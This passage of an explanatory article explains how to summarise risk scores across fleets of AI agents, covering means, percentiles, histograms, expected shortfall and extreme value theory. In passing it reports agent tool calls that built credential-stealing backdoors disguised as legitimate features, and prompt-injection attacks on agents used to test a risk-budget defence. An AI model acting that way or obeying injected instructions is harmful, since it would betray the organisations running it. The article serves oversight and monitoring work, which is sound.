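|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | 10 | 4 |
| Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Deaths | 296 | 387 |
| Deaths per billion passengers | 65 | 78 |

By either measure, fatal accidents became rarer but deaths rose. The average fatal accident killed about 30 people in 2024 and about 97 in 2025. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in Ahmedabad accounted for 260 of the 387 deaths in 2025. Both sets of figures are correct, but a reader who saw only one would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

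A fleet of agents could likewise have fewer incidents in a year and lose more money. Adding up expected losses instead of probabilities accounts for severity, but averaging those losses can make a disaster look minor. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a small share of an agent's runs is extremely costly and the rest cost almost nothing, the mean cost is roughly that share multiplied by the extreme cost, which can still be small. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 million adds only $50 to the mean.

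### Adding harmless actions lowers the mean

Suppose the fleet on Day A takes another million actions, each with a score of 0.0000001. These raise the expected number of incidents from 2.1 to 2.2. But the number of actions doubles, so the mean score falls from 0.0000021 to 0.0000011. A chart of the mean would show risk almost halving, even though the expected number of incidents rose slightly and the ten dangerous actions were still there.

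This kind of dilution can be unintentional. The organisation might give its agents more routine work, or a new model might check its progress after every command. An engineer might change the logs so that reading a file counts as an action. In each case the mean falls, although the dangerous actions are as dangerous as before.

The total is therefore the better summary for estimating how much harm to expect or how much reviewing the fleet needs, especially when the fleet is growing. ISHN's *Workplaces can learn from commercial aviation* describes how growth posed a problem for US airlines in the 1990s. Their fatal accident rate had stopped falling, and forecasters expected flying to double in 15 to 20 years. At an unchanged rate, accidents would have doubled too, and the industry worried about how the public would react.

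Fleets of agents can grow much faster than that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the user base of its coding agent, Claude Code, doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If a fleet doubles in six weeks, its risk per action has to halve in that time to keep the expected number of incidents level.

Totals are unsuitable for comparing fleets of different sizes. Suppose one fleet takes 10 million actions a day with 5 expected incidents, and another takes 100,000 with 1 expected incident. The first fleet has the larger total, but the second has 10 expected incidents per million actions, compared with 0.5 for the first. A risk owner looking for problems with agents' permissions or instructions would therefore examine the second fleet.

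A rate also depends on what the organisation divides by. If two fleets do the same job with the same expected harm, but one takes 80 steps per task and the other takes 40, the first will look half as risky per action. Dividing by completed tasks removes that difference if the tasks are similar.

The total, the rate and the number of actions are easy to report together because the total is the rate multiplied by the number of actions. If expected incidents double, an unchanged rate means the fleet has grown, while an unchanged number of actions means the work has become riskier or the agents worse. This all assumes that the very low scores are accurate.

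### Percentiles leave out the size of the worst scores

Percentiles are popular in software monitoring partly because a few extreme values can distort a mean. *DDSketch* (Masson, Rim and Lee, 2019) gives an example from Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Most requests to a web application finish within milliseconds, but a few can take minutes. In the paper's data, the average waiting time was closer to the 75th percentile than to the median, so it poorly described an ordinary user's wait. The median and the 99th percentile give an engineer a better idea of how the service feels to most users.

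Risk is different because most of the expected harm may come from the extreme values. The 99.9th percentile does not show how far above it the highest scores are. If the ten dangerous actions on Day A scored 1 instead of 0.2, they would certainly cause ten incidents, but the 99.9th percentile would still be 0.0000001. Measures of the worst scores, such as the maximum or the expected shortfall (the average score of the riskiest X% of actions), would rise.

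A percentile has the advantage of working even when the scores are only ordinal. One absurdly high score, perhaps from a monitor fault, also barely moves it. It is a reasonable way to detect a broad shift in the fleet's behaviour. For example, both the median and the 99.9th percentile correctly show that a typical action is riskier on Day B than on Day A.

Harmless actions can also lower a percentile, sometimes much more abruptly than they lower the mean. Suppose 2,000 actions in a million score 0.2 and the rest score 0.0000001. The dangerous actions are 0.2% of the total, so the 99.9th percentile is 0.2. If the fleet then takes another million harmless actions, the dangerous ones are only 0.1% of the total, and the 99.9th percentile drops to 0.0000001. The mean halves and the percentile falls by a factor of two million, but the expected number of incidents is still about 400.

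### High percentiles are noisy

A higher percentile brings the cut-off closer to the dangerous actions but leaves fewer scores above it. On Day A, even the 99.999th percentile is 0.0000001, because exactly ten of the million scores lie above it. If eleven actions were dangerous instead of ten, it would be 0.2, which is two million times as high.

Few real distributions jump so sharply, but high percentiles still vary a lot from day to day. If we treat today's scores as a random sample of the fleet's usual behaviour, the standard deviation of the number of scores above the fleet's long-run 99.9th percentile is roughly the square root of the expected number. With 25,000 sessions a day, we expect 25 such scores with a standard deviation of 5, so most days will have between 15 and 35.

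| Scores in the summary | Expected number above the 99.9th percentile | Where the long-run 99.9th percentile probably lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 actions | 1,000 | Between about the 940th and 1,060th highest scores |
| 25,000 sessions | 25 | Between about the 15th and 35th highest scores |
| 1,000 agents | 1 | Above about the fourth highest score |

With a thousand agents, there is a 37% chance that none of a given day's scores reaches the long-run 99.9th percentile. A dashboard can still show a 99.9th percentile for that day, but it will essentially be the score of the worst or second-worst agent.

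This matters more when scores rise steeply near the top. If the tenth-highest score is ten times the hundredth-highest, and the rest follow the same pattern, the 15th-highest session score is more than twice the 35th-highest. The reported percentile could then double between two days on which the fleet was equally risky. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats sessions as independent, while those with the same instructions or the same faulty tool tend to go wrong together.

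An organisation can reduce the noise by pooling a week or a month of scores, but it will then take longer to notice changes. It can also print the percentile alongside the number of scores beyond it, so that a reader can see whether the figure is based on 1,000 cases or one.

### Team percentiles do not combine into a fleet percentile

Large organisations often compute statistics separately for each team or hour and combine them later. This works for totals, because the fleet's expected incidents are the sum of the teams' expected incidents. It also works for means if each team reports its sum and its number of actions, but it does not work for percentiles.

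Suppose ten teams each take 1,000 actions. In nine teams, every action scores 1%. In the tenth, Team X, some actions score 40% and the rest score 1%. The table compares two versions of Team X.

| Team X's actions that score 40% | Team X's 99th percentile | 99th percentile in each other team | Average of the ten percentiles | True 99th percentile of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 1% | 4.9% | 1% |
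| 200 | 40% | 1% | 4.9% | 40% |

The ten teams report the same percentiles in both rows, but the fleet's true percentile is 1% in one row and 40% in the other, so no formula could calculate it from the teams' percentiles alone. Weighting the teams by size does not help, because all ten are the same size.

Documentation for monitoring software warns against averaging percentiles in this way. *Histograms and summaries*, a guide for the widely used open-source monitoring system Prometheus, says that doing so gives "statistically nonsensical values". *Why Histograms?*, from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software, gives the example of two machines that each report a 90th percentile. Nobody can accurately calculate the combined 90th percentile from those two figures. The same applies to 24 hourly percentiles. A plain average of them also gives a quiet hour at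 night as much weight as the busiest hour of the day.

Teams can solve this by each sending a histogram, which counts how many scores fall into each of a fixed set of ranges, or buckets. Since every team uses the same buckets, software can add the counts. In the first row of the table, the fleet has 9,950 scores in the bucket that contains 1% and 50 in the bucket that contains 40%. In the second row, the counts are 9,800 and 200. In both cases, counting up from the lowest bucket until 99% of the scores are included gives the correct bucket for the 99th percentile.

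Overseers can also use a histogram to answer questions that nobody thought of when setting up the system. OpenTelemetry points out that when a 99th percentile breaches a limit, a histogram shows whether the problem affects 1%, 10% or 50% of cases, while the percentile alone does not. For a fleet, it is often useful to know how many actions scored above 10%. Ten did on Day A and none did on Day B, so this count distinguishes the two days. Overseers can also add these counts across teams.

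The accuracy depends on where the buckets begin and end. If no boundary lies at 10%, the software must estimate how many scores in the surrounding bucket are above 10%. An organisation should therefore put boundaries at any thresholds it uses for decisions. Equal-width buckets would be a bad choice for probabilities, since a first bucket from 0 to 1% would contain all of Day B's scores and 99.999% of Day A's.

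DDSketch, the method that Masson and colleagues developed, uses buckets that widen in proportion to the values in them. It belongs to a family of compact summaries called sketches, which estimate percentiles without keeping all the data. To guarantee that a reported percentile is within a proportion α of the true value, it sets

γ = (1 + α) / (1 − α)

and makes each bucket's upper boundary γ times its lower one. For an error of at most 1%, γ is about 1.02. Covering every score from 1 in 10 million up to 1 then takes about 800 buckets, so each team can send some 800 counts instead of a million scores. If the number of buckets exceeds a set limit, DDSketch merges the lowest ones first, which preserves accuracy at the top. A score of exactly zero needs a separate count, because the buckets cover only positive numbers.

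Some other sketches keep the answer's position in the sorted list, instead of its value, within a guaranteed error. Masson and colleagues use two million web requests to show why this can be inadequate. A sketch that may be off by half a percentage point can return anything from the 98.5th to the 99.5th percentile for the 99th, which in their data meant anything from 2 seconds to 20. The same error would be worse for a fleet's 99.9th percentile, since the sketch could return anything from the 99.4th percentile to the maximum. On Day A, that range would include both 0.0000001 and 0.2.

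*Almost Optimal Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Full Mergeability* (Domes and Veselý, 2026) presents a sketch whose permitted error in position shrinks towards the end of the list. With a relative error of 1%, its answer for the 99.9th percentile of a million scores should be at most about ten places from the correct one. The sketch is also fully mergeable, meaning that its error stays within the limit however many times and in whatever order software merges smaller sketches into larger ones. This suits an organisation that merges team sketches into department sketches, and those into one for the whole fleet. In early experiments that built sketches by merging, the new sketch had about half the error of ReqSketch, the leading earlier method of this type.

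Many practitioners use another sketch, the t-digest. Domes and Veselý describe it as usually very accurate but with no worst-case guarantee, and some data can make its error almost arbitrarily large. Before relying on it, an organisation could test it on data like Day A's, with nearly a million identical scores and a handful of extreme ones.

Even a perfect sketch reproduces only the distribution of scores. It can show that ten actions scored 0.2 but not which ten, so the organisation still has to keep the records of its highest-scoring actions.

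### Anthropic's study of agents in use

The largest published example of this kind of summary is Anthropic's study from February 2026. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other organisations' software uses its models. A tool call is one request by an agent to use a tool, so it corresponds to an action. Claude, Anthropic's own model, scored the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). It also scored autonomy, or how far the agent was acting without explicit human instructions.

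Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and calculated each cluster's mean scores. The highest mean risk it lists is 6.0, for building backdoors that steal access keys while looking like legitimate software features. The next highest are 4.8, for moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, and 4.4, for retrieving patients' medical records. Fixing bugs in live web applications averages 3.6. The vast majority of calls were low-risk.

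A cluster's mean can hide a few very risky calls. One cluster, automated checks on whether a system is running properly, had a mean risk of 1.1. A set of 1,000 calls would have that mean if 989 scored 1 and 11 scored 10. Nothing suggests that this cluster's scores were distributed that way, but the mean cannot rule it out. Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements, so the difference between 4.4 and 4.8 should not carry much weight.

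In the same study, about 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example), but that is about 8,000 calls in the sample. A fleet that took a million similar actions a day would take about 8,000 irreversible ones daily.

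These percentages also do not show how often the features occur together. If 0.8% of about a million calls are irreversible and 27% have no apparent human involvement, anywhere from zero to about 8,000 calls could be both. If the two features were unrelated, the number would be about 2,200. A risk owner would want to count these calls directly, because a mistake in one of them is permanent and apparently nobody is there to stop it.

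Anthropic warns that although its headline numbers are reassuring, "these averages can obscure deployments at the frontier", meaning the uses with the most risk and autonomy. Its sampling method contributes to this because it sampled individual calls, which gives work with many steps, such as repeatedly editing files, a larger share of the sample than jobs that need only a few calls. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. An average over the whole sample therefore largely reflects routine coding, even if a few customers use agents for something much more dangerous.

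The system automatically excludes any cluster with too few distinct calls or too few customers, so a task that only a handful of customers give to their agents does not appear. This rule is understandable in a study designed to protect customers' privacy, but an organisation that copied it for its own fleet could miss a single agent doing something dangerous that no other agent does.

The highest-risk clusters may also overstate the danger. Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and it believes many of the apparent thefts of data were tests. The actions in the cluster with a mean of 6.0 might come largely from security researchers checking whether a model would build a backdoor. An organisation can avoid this uncertainty about its own agents by labelling its tests and reporting them separately.

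Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, where it measured the length of each turn, meaning how long the agent worked before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anyone who followed only the median would have missed this increase.

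These figures measure time, not risk, although a longer turn gives an agent more opportunity to act before a person looks at its work. The published curve is a seven-day rolling average. If Anthropic averaged daily percentiles to produce it, the curve is a reasonable way to show a trend, but it is not the same measure as the 99.9th percentile of all the turns in a week.

The 99.9th percentile then declined somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that rapid growth in users may have changed the mix of sessions, and that people may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays. If growth was the main cause, the most ambitious users may have run their agents for as long as before, while many shorter turns from new users lowered the percentile. Reporting the number of turns longer than 45 minutes alongside the percentile would help distinguish between the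 two explanations.

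## Do measures built from the worst actions do better?

Four common measures use only the worst actions: the maximum score, a list of the k highest-scoring actions, a count of actions above a threshold, and expected shortfall, which is the average score of the worst x% of actions. The table applies these measures to Day A, which has ten dangerous actions, and Day B, when a million actions are equally safe. In place of the list, it shows the average of the 1,000 highest scores. The last two columns show each day with a complication added.

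| Measure | Day A | Day B | Day A plus a million harmless actions | Day B with one faulty score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.2 | 0.0000021 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Actions scoring above 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Average of the 1,000 highest scores | 0.002 | 0.0000021 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.0000021 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

All four measures in the table are, correctly, far higher on Day A than on Day B, whereas the mean is the same on both days and the 99.9th percentile is higher on Day B. The four measures differ in how they respond to harmless actions and to errors by the monitor.

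### The maximum grows with the fleet

The maximum is the highest score of the day. It always reflects the most dangerous action that the monitor has recognised, and harmless work cannot dilute it. But it depends heavily on the number of actions. Suppose one action in 100,000 scores 0.5 and the rest score close to zero. A fleet that takes 10,000 actions a day has about a 10% chance of producing a 0.5 on a given day, while a fleet that takes a million is almost certain to produce one. The agents are equally risky per action, but an executive who compares the two maxima will think the larger fleet has worse agents.

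Samples of a fixed size make it fair to compare fleets of different sizes. Software can draw 10,000 actions at random from each fleet, record the highest score, repeat this many times and average the results. On Day A the average would be about 0.019, because roughly 9.6% of such samples contain at least one of the ten dangerous actions. A fleet with 20 dangerous actions among two million would get almost the same figure. The average only helps to compare fleets, and a reviewer still has to find the dangerous actions.

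One faulty score is enough to set the maximum, as the last column shows. Pramod and colleagues found monitors that give the top score to many harmless cases. With a monitor like that, both the maximum and the expected shortfall over the worst 0.1% would be at the top of the scale every day.

### Lists and counts

A reviewer can act on a list of the k worst actions more easily than on any single number, because each entry is a case to open. k can naturally be set to the number of cases the reviewers have time for. With k at 20, the list for Day A contains all ten dangerous actions and ten harmless ones. With k at 5, it contains only five of the ten dangerous actions, and reviewers can't tell that there are more. Printing the score of the first action left off the list would reveal the omission, because if the sixth action also scores 0.2, the list is too short. On Day B, a million actions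 have the same score, so any list would be an arbitrary selection from them.

The number of actions scoring above a threshold grows in proportion to the fleet, so dividing it by the total number of actions gives a rate that is comparable across fleets. A faulty score adds only one to the count. However, a score of 0.11 counts the same as a score of 0.99, and the result depends on the choice of threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, Day A's count would be zero. Counts at several thresholds, such as 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, are much harder to misread.

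### Expected shortfall of the scores

To calculate expected shortfall over the worst 0.1% of a million actions, we average the 1,000 highest scores. On Day A these are ten scores of 0.2 and 990 of 0.0000001, which average 0.002 and add up to about 2. If the scores are calibrated, that sum is the number of incidents a team could expect to prevent by examining those 1,000 actions and stopping the bad ones.

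Harmless actions can still dilute the expected shortfall. If another million harmless actions are added to Day A, the worst 0.1% becomes 2,000 actions and the expected shortfall halves, although the danger is the same. Averaging a fixed number of the worst actions avoids this, but it makes larger fleets look worse, as the maximum does. A fixed number therefore suits a risk owner who follows one fleet over time with the same reviewers, while a fixed share suits comparisons between fleets.

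Tied scores can ruin the calculation. A common shortcut is to average every score at or above the chosen percentile. On Day A the 99.9th percentile is 0.0000001, so every action is at or above it, and the shortcut returns the ordinary mean. Day A and Day B then look identical again. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, give a definition that handles ties correctly:

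expected shortfall at level α = 1/(1 − α) × the integral of the u-th quantile, for u from α to 1

A quantile is a percentile written as a fraction, so α is 0.999 for the worst 0.1%. Research papers often call the same measure conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

Expected shortfall doesn't always reveal something that the mean misses. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 language models and had three models, two of them among the 11, score the answers for harm. They ranked the 11 models by mean score and by expected shortfall, the average of the worst 5% of scores (about 45 prompts). The two rankings are the same except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are next to each other in both, swap places. Abhishek and colleagues report that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but no pair in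 their overall results does. The means vary more across models than the expected shortfalls do, by a factor of almost 14 compared with five.

These models seem to differ across the whole range of prompts, so the mean and the tail move together. Expected shortfall is more informative when a few cases account for most of the risk, as on Day A. The *SHARP* scores are also ordinal, so the average of the worst 5% depends on how the scale spaces its values. Abhishek and colleagues could not statistically distinguish some neighbouring models and recommend sorting models into tiers.

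### Why banks moved away from value at risk

So far, "the worst 0.1%" has meant a share of actions. Banks apply the same arithmetic to a portfolio's possible losses over a period, so "the worst 5%" means the worst 5% of possible outcomes. An organisation can do the same with its fleet's total loss over a day or a month.

Value at risk is a percentile of loss. If a fleet's 95% value at risk for a day is $10,000, there is at least a 95% chance that it will lose $10,000 or less that day. Like any percentile, the figure would be the same whether the losses above it were $11,000 or $50 million.

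The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its market risk rules to capture "tail risk" and keep banks adequately funded under stress. The Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* later replaced the 2016 version and kept the change. Under the Committee's *Internal models approach*, in force since 2023, banks that use their own models must calculate expected shortfall daily at the 97.5% level, for the whole bank and for each trading desk. The same rules still require value at risk for the risk that borrowers default.

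Another reason for the change is that the value at risk of a combined portfolio can exceed the sum of its parts' values at risk. Suppose two teams of agents each have a 4% chance of losing $100,000 in a month and otherwise lose nothing. Each team has a 96% chance of no loss, so its 95% value at risk is zero. If the teams' losses are independent, the chance that neither loses anything is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%. That is below 95%, so the value at risk for both together is $100,000.

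For one team, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 4% in which it loses $100,000 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so its expected shortfall is $80,000. For both teams together, the worst 5% consists of the 0.16% in which they lose $200,000 and another 4.84% in which they lose $100,000, so their combined expected shortfall is $103,200.

| Losses in thousands of dollars | 95% value at risk | 95% expected shortfall |
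|---|---|---|
| One team | 0 | 80 |
| Sum of the two teams' separate figures | 0 | 160 |
| Both teams together, if independent | 100 | 103.2 |
| Both teams together, if one fault always hits both | 0 | 160 |

An executive who added up the teams' values at risk would get zero, but the fleet's true value at risk is $100,000. In the last row, the same fault always hits both teams, so there is a 4% chance of losing $200,000 at once, yet value at risk drops back to zero. Value at risk is therefore lower for the more dangerous arrangement, whereas expected shortfall is higher.

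*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and calls measures with all four coherent. If one portfolio loses at least as much as another in every outcome, its risk must be at least as high. Doubling every loss must double the risk. Adding a guaranteed loss of $10 must raise the risk by $10. The risk of a combination must not exceed the sum of its parts' risks, a property called subadditivity. Expected shortfall has all four properties, but value at risk, which is a percentile of losses, can lack subadditivity. Adding up the teams' expected shortfalls therefore gives an upper limit on the fleet's, however the teams' losses are related, while adding up their percentiles may not.

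Rau-Bredow (2019) criticises subadditivity in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, pointing out that mergers can create risk. If a bank with risky assets merges with one that has borrowed heavily from other banks, a loss on the risky assets can bring down the merged bank and then its lenders. If the banks had stayed separate, the borrower would have survived. Similarly, if an organisation gives two teams of agents the same credentials, a mistake by one can damage the other's systems.

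This is a good reason to be careful about connecting teams, but a weaker reason to abandon expected shortfall. Subadditivity assumes that combining losses doesn't change them. If sharing credentials makes the losses larger, the sum of the old figures is no longer an upper limit, and the organisation has to estimate the new losses and recalculate.

Sharing a model can also stop a large fleet from spreading its risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves that when many agents depend on one foundation model, a shared fault keeps the fleet's expected shortfall above a minimum that does not shrink as the fleet grows. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 4% chance of losing $1,000 in a month. The expected shortfall, measured here as the average loss per agent in the worst 5% of months, is about $53 if the agents fail independently and $800 if they all fail together.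 Adding more agents of the same kind does not lower the $800.

Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, conclude that monitoring cannot remove this floor and that organisations have to limit their dependence on any single model in advance. The first conclusion depends on the assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. This assumption fits a monitor that reads finished sessions, but it fits less well if the monitor holds a command until a person approves it. Their numbers are illustrative, so the size of the floor in a real fleet is unknown.

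### How much data expected shortfall needs

The usual objection to expected shortfall is that it depends on the cases with the least data. Suppose each session has a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing. The true expected shortfall over the worst 1% of sessions is $50,000. To estimate this from records of 1,000 sessions, an analyst would average the ten worst. There is a 61% chance that none of the 1,000 sessions lost anything, in which case the estimate is zero. If any did, the estimate is at least $100,000. With 100,000 sessions, the estimate will usually be between $36,000 and $64,000.

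The 99% value at risk would be zero in nearly every sample, but it is this stable only because it leaves out the million-dollar losses.

Studies of financial losses disagree about which measure is harder to estimate. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) says that with heavy tails, where extreme losses are relatively common, the error is typically much larger for expected shortfall than for a high percentile. *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (2026) also finds expected shortfall less stable than value at risk at the same level. Estimates generally got worse when the data came from overlapping periods. A fleet report that uses a rolling seven-day window has the same problem, because neighbouring windows share six days.

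However, *Relative Bound and Asymptotic Comparison of Expectile with Respect to Expected Shortfall* (2019) shows that when tails are heavy and the level is close to 100%, value at risk needs more observations than expected shortfall to guarantee the same limit on the chance of a large error. This guarantee covers the worst case, so typical errors can still be larger for expected shortfall, and an organisation should plan for these larger errors.

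Emmer and colleagues describe research in which adding one data point changed expected shortfall much more than value at risk. They reply that large losses in finance and insurance are real events, and that insurers may record large claims more accurately than small ones. This is a good defence for a fleet's recorded losses, but it works poorly for risk scores because a monitor can return an extreme score by mistake. Someone should therefore check the highest scores before including them in the average.

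Tests of agents before deployment are usually small. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for finding the smallest amount of human review an agent needs to meet a reliability target. Where the severity of failures matters, an organisation can add a limit on expected shortfall. The paper's case study has 750 cases, so the worst 1% is seven or eight cases.

Extra test runs use a lot of resources, and most of them go well. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes a more efficient method, which starts with a small set of trial runs, estimates which steps contribute most to the uncertainty in expected shortfall, and then tests those steps more often. One such step might be the moment after a tool has returned a wrong value, which complete runs rarely reach. The method works in a test environment, where engineers can start an agent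 from any step.

Pan and colleagues used a measure related to expected shortfall to control agents as they work. Their system gives each session a risk budget. Before each step, it samples several possible results, scores how bad each would be, and gives the worst ones more weight. It then checks whether the weighted score fits within the remaining budget, so risky early steps leave less of the budget for later ones.

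In tests where attackers hid instructions in material the agent would read, the system cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 70B from 45.5% to 13.95%, while the best rival defence cut it to 34.5%. On Qwen2 72B, the system barely beat the best rival, with a success rate of 17.05% against 17.5%. These results compare whole defence systems, so they don't show how much giving extra weight to the worst outcomes helped. The system's cost scores come from rules and a language model's judgement, so a budget set in those scores doesn't limit financial losses.

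### Checking a forecast of expected shortfall

Calculating the expected shortfall of yesterday's scores takes only arithmetic, but forecasts of next month's losses should be checked against what happens. Banks call this check backtesting. Value at risk is simple to backtest because, if the 99% figure is right, losses should exceed it on about 1% of days.

To compare two forecasters, we need a penalty that is lowest on average for the one who reports the truth. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if such a penalty exists. Squared error works for the mean. For the 99th percentile, we can charge 99 cents for every dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast, and 1 cent for every dollar by which it falls short. Gneiting (2009) proved in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that no such penalty exists for expected shortfall on its own.

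Suppose, for example, that a fleet loses exactly $10 on a steady day, while on an erratic day it has a 25% chance of losing $20 and otherwise loses nothing. To keep the numbers simple, we take expected shortfall as the average loss over the worst 50% of outcomes, which is $10 on both kinds of day. A working penalty would have to be lowest on average for a forecast of $10 on each kind of day, so it would also be lowest for $10 on a day when a coin toss decides which kind it will be. But the expected shortfall for the coin-toss day is $12.50, so the penalty would reward a wrong forecast.

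Forecasters can solve this problem by reporting two numbers. Fissler and Ziegel proved in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) that value at risk and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair. Intuitively, once value at risk tells us where the tail begins, expected shortfall is the mean of the losses beyond that point, and we can score forecasts of a mean. An organisation comparing two suppliers' loss forecasts should therefore ask each for both figures.

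Elicitability matters less for checking a single model. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) explain in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* that a traditional backtest checks only whether one model's estimates are consistent with the outcomes, which does not require an elicitable measure. But such a test can pass a mediocre model. In their simulations of 250 days, one method used a daily signal about returns and another ignored it. Traditional tests tended to accept the method that ignored the signal, but a direct comparison showed that the other method was better.

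Emmer and colleagues suggest a simpler check that replaces expected shortfall with four percentiles and tests each one. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) develops this idea into a joint test of several percentiles. For a fleet, this means counting how often losses exceeded each forecast percentile, which most risk owners could follow.

All of these checks need a lot of data at extreme levels. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) tested samples of up to 6,000 observations and found that even quite large underestimates often took a large sample to detect. It recommends using more than 6,000 for levels above 99%. At one total per day, collecting 6,000 observations takes more than 16 years. Sessions accumulate much faster, but they are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would.

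### Losses, and the cap on them

Expected shortfall calculated from probabilities alone still ignores severity. Suppose Day A's ten dangerous actions fail independently and each would cost $1,000 if it went wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the low-scoring actions are payments, each with a 1-in-10-million chance of going to the wrong account. The expected shortfall of the scores is 0.002 whether those payments are for $5 or $50 million, but the expected shortfall of the day's total loss depends almost entirely on the size of the payments.

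| Loss if a payment goes wrong | 99.9% value at risk | 99.9% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6,000 | about $7,000 |
| $5 million | $6,000 | about $500,000 |
| $50 million | $6,000 | about $5 million |
| $500 million | $6,000 | about $50 million |

There is a 1-in-10,000 chance that one of the 1,000 payments goes wrong that day. That chance is too small to change the value at risk, but these failures make up a tenth of the worst 0.1% of outcomes, so the expected shortfall in the lower three rows is about a tenth of whatever loss we assume. If an analyst has no record of such a failure and enters $50 million because it seems a reasonable maximum, the headline figure of $5 million comes from that guess. The figure is equally sensitive to the probability. If the probability were ten times higher, at 1 in a million per payment, the expected shortfall would be about $50 million.

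Without a cap on losses, expected shortfall may not exist. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* notes that this happens when the mean loss is infinite, and that an analysis of banks' operational losses had reported distributions of that kind. Real losses are finite, but if the data look like this, the average keeps rising as larger losses arrive, and its limit depends on the assumed maximum loss.

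A report should therefore state the cap and where it came from, and show the result for a higher and a lower cap. The Basel Committee takes a cautious approach to a similar problem in banking. If a bank cannot offer an acceptable stress scenario for a risk that is hard to model, it must use the maximum possible loss. For a fleet of agents, that would be the largest loss their permissions allow.

The best cap is one that software enforces. If the risk owner limits each payment to $100,000, the expected shortfall in this example drops from about $5 million to about $16,000, and nobody has to guess how large a mistaken payment could be.

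## Can the worst failure still to come be forecast from past scores?

Expected shortfall averages the worst cases on record, or the worst that an analyst has assumed. In most fleets the worst failure hasn't happened yet, and an executive deciding whether to double the number of agents wants to know how bad it could be. Engineers have the same problem when they have 50 years of flood records and need a wall that will hold back a flood expected once in 500 years. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates how a distribution continues beyond the largest values seen.

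Researchers have recently applied the theory to language models. Their forecasts are often within a factor of ten when later prompts are of the same kinds as those tested, but can be far too low when the test lacks a rare, dangerous kind of prompt. None of the main studies tested a fleet of agents at work.

### Maxima and excesses

Extreme value theory uses only the largest values. One of the two ways to select them, the block maxima method, divides the record into equal blocks, such as days, and keeps the highest value from each. Under mild conditions, the maxima of large blocks approximately follow a single family of distributions, whatever the distribution of the individual values. A year of scores gives 365 daily maxima, but if the year's five worst actions all happened on one day, the method keeps only the worst of them.

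The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every value above a high threshold. The amount by which a value passes the threshold is its excess. As Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, explain, excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

share of excesses larger than x = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess. The shape ξ (xi) determines how heavy the tail is, meaning how slowly larger excesses become rarer.

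- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and has no upper limit. With ξ = 0.5, very large excesses become only about 100 times rarer when their size grows tenfold.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−x/σ), and each further step of size σ leaves about 37% of the excesses.
- If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|.

According to *Quantile-based bias correction and uncertainty quantification of extreme event attribution statements* (2016), analysts usually estimate a negative shape parameter ξ for temperature and a zero or positive one for rainfall. A fleet's losses could have a heavy tail like rainfall's unless something, such as a payment limit, caps them. If ξ is 1 or more, the mean loss is infinite and expected shortfall doesn't exist.

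### The loss that one action in a million exceeds

Engineers usually want a return level, such as the height that a river exceeds once in 100 years on average. For a fleet, it could be the loss that one action in a million exceeds. *Deviance Voronoi Residuals for Space-Time Point Process Models* (2024), a study of earthquake insurance, gives the formula for the level that one observation in m exceeds:

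return level = u + (σ/ξ) × [(m × q)^ξ − 1]

Here u is the threshold and q is the share of observations above it. When ξ is zero, the level is u + σ × log(m × q), where log is the natural logarithm.

In a hypothetical fleet, one action in 10,000 loses more than $1,000, and the scale parameter is also $1,000. The return levels then depend almost entirely on the shape parameter.

| Shape ξ | Loss that one action in a million exceeds | Loss that one action in 100 million exceeds |
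|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $2,800 | $2,980 |
| 0 | $5,600 | $10,200 |
| 0.5 | $19,000 | $199,000 |
| 1 | $100,000 | $10 million |

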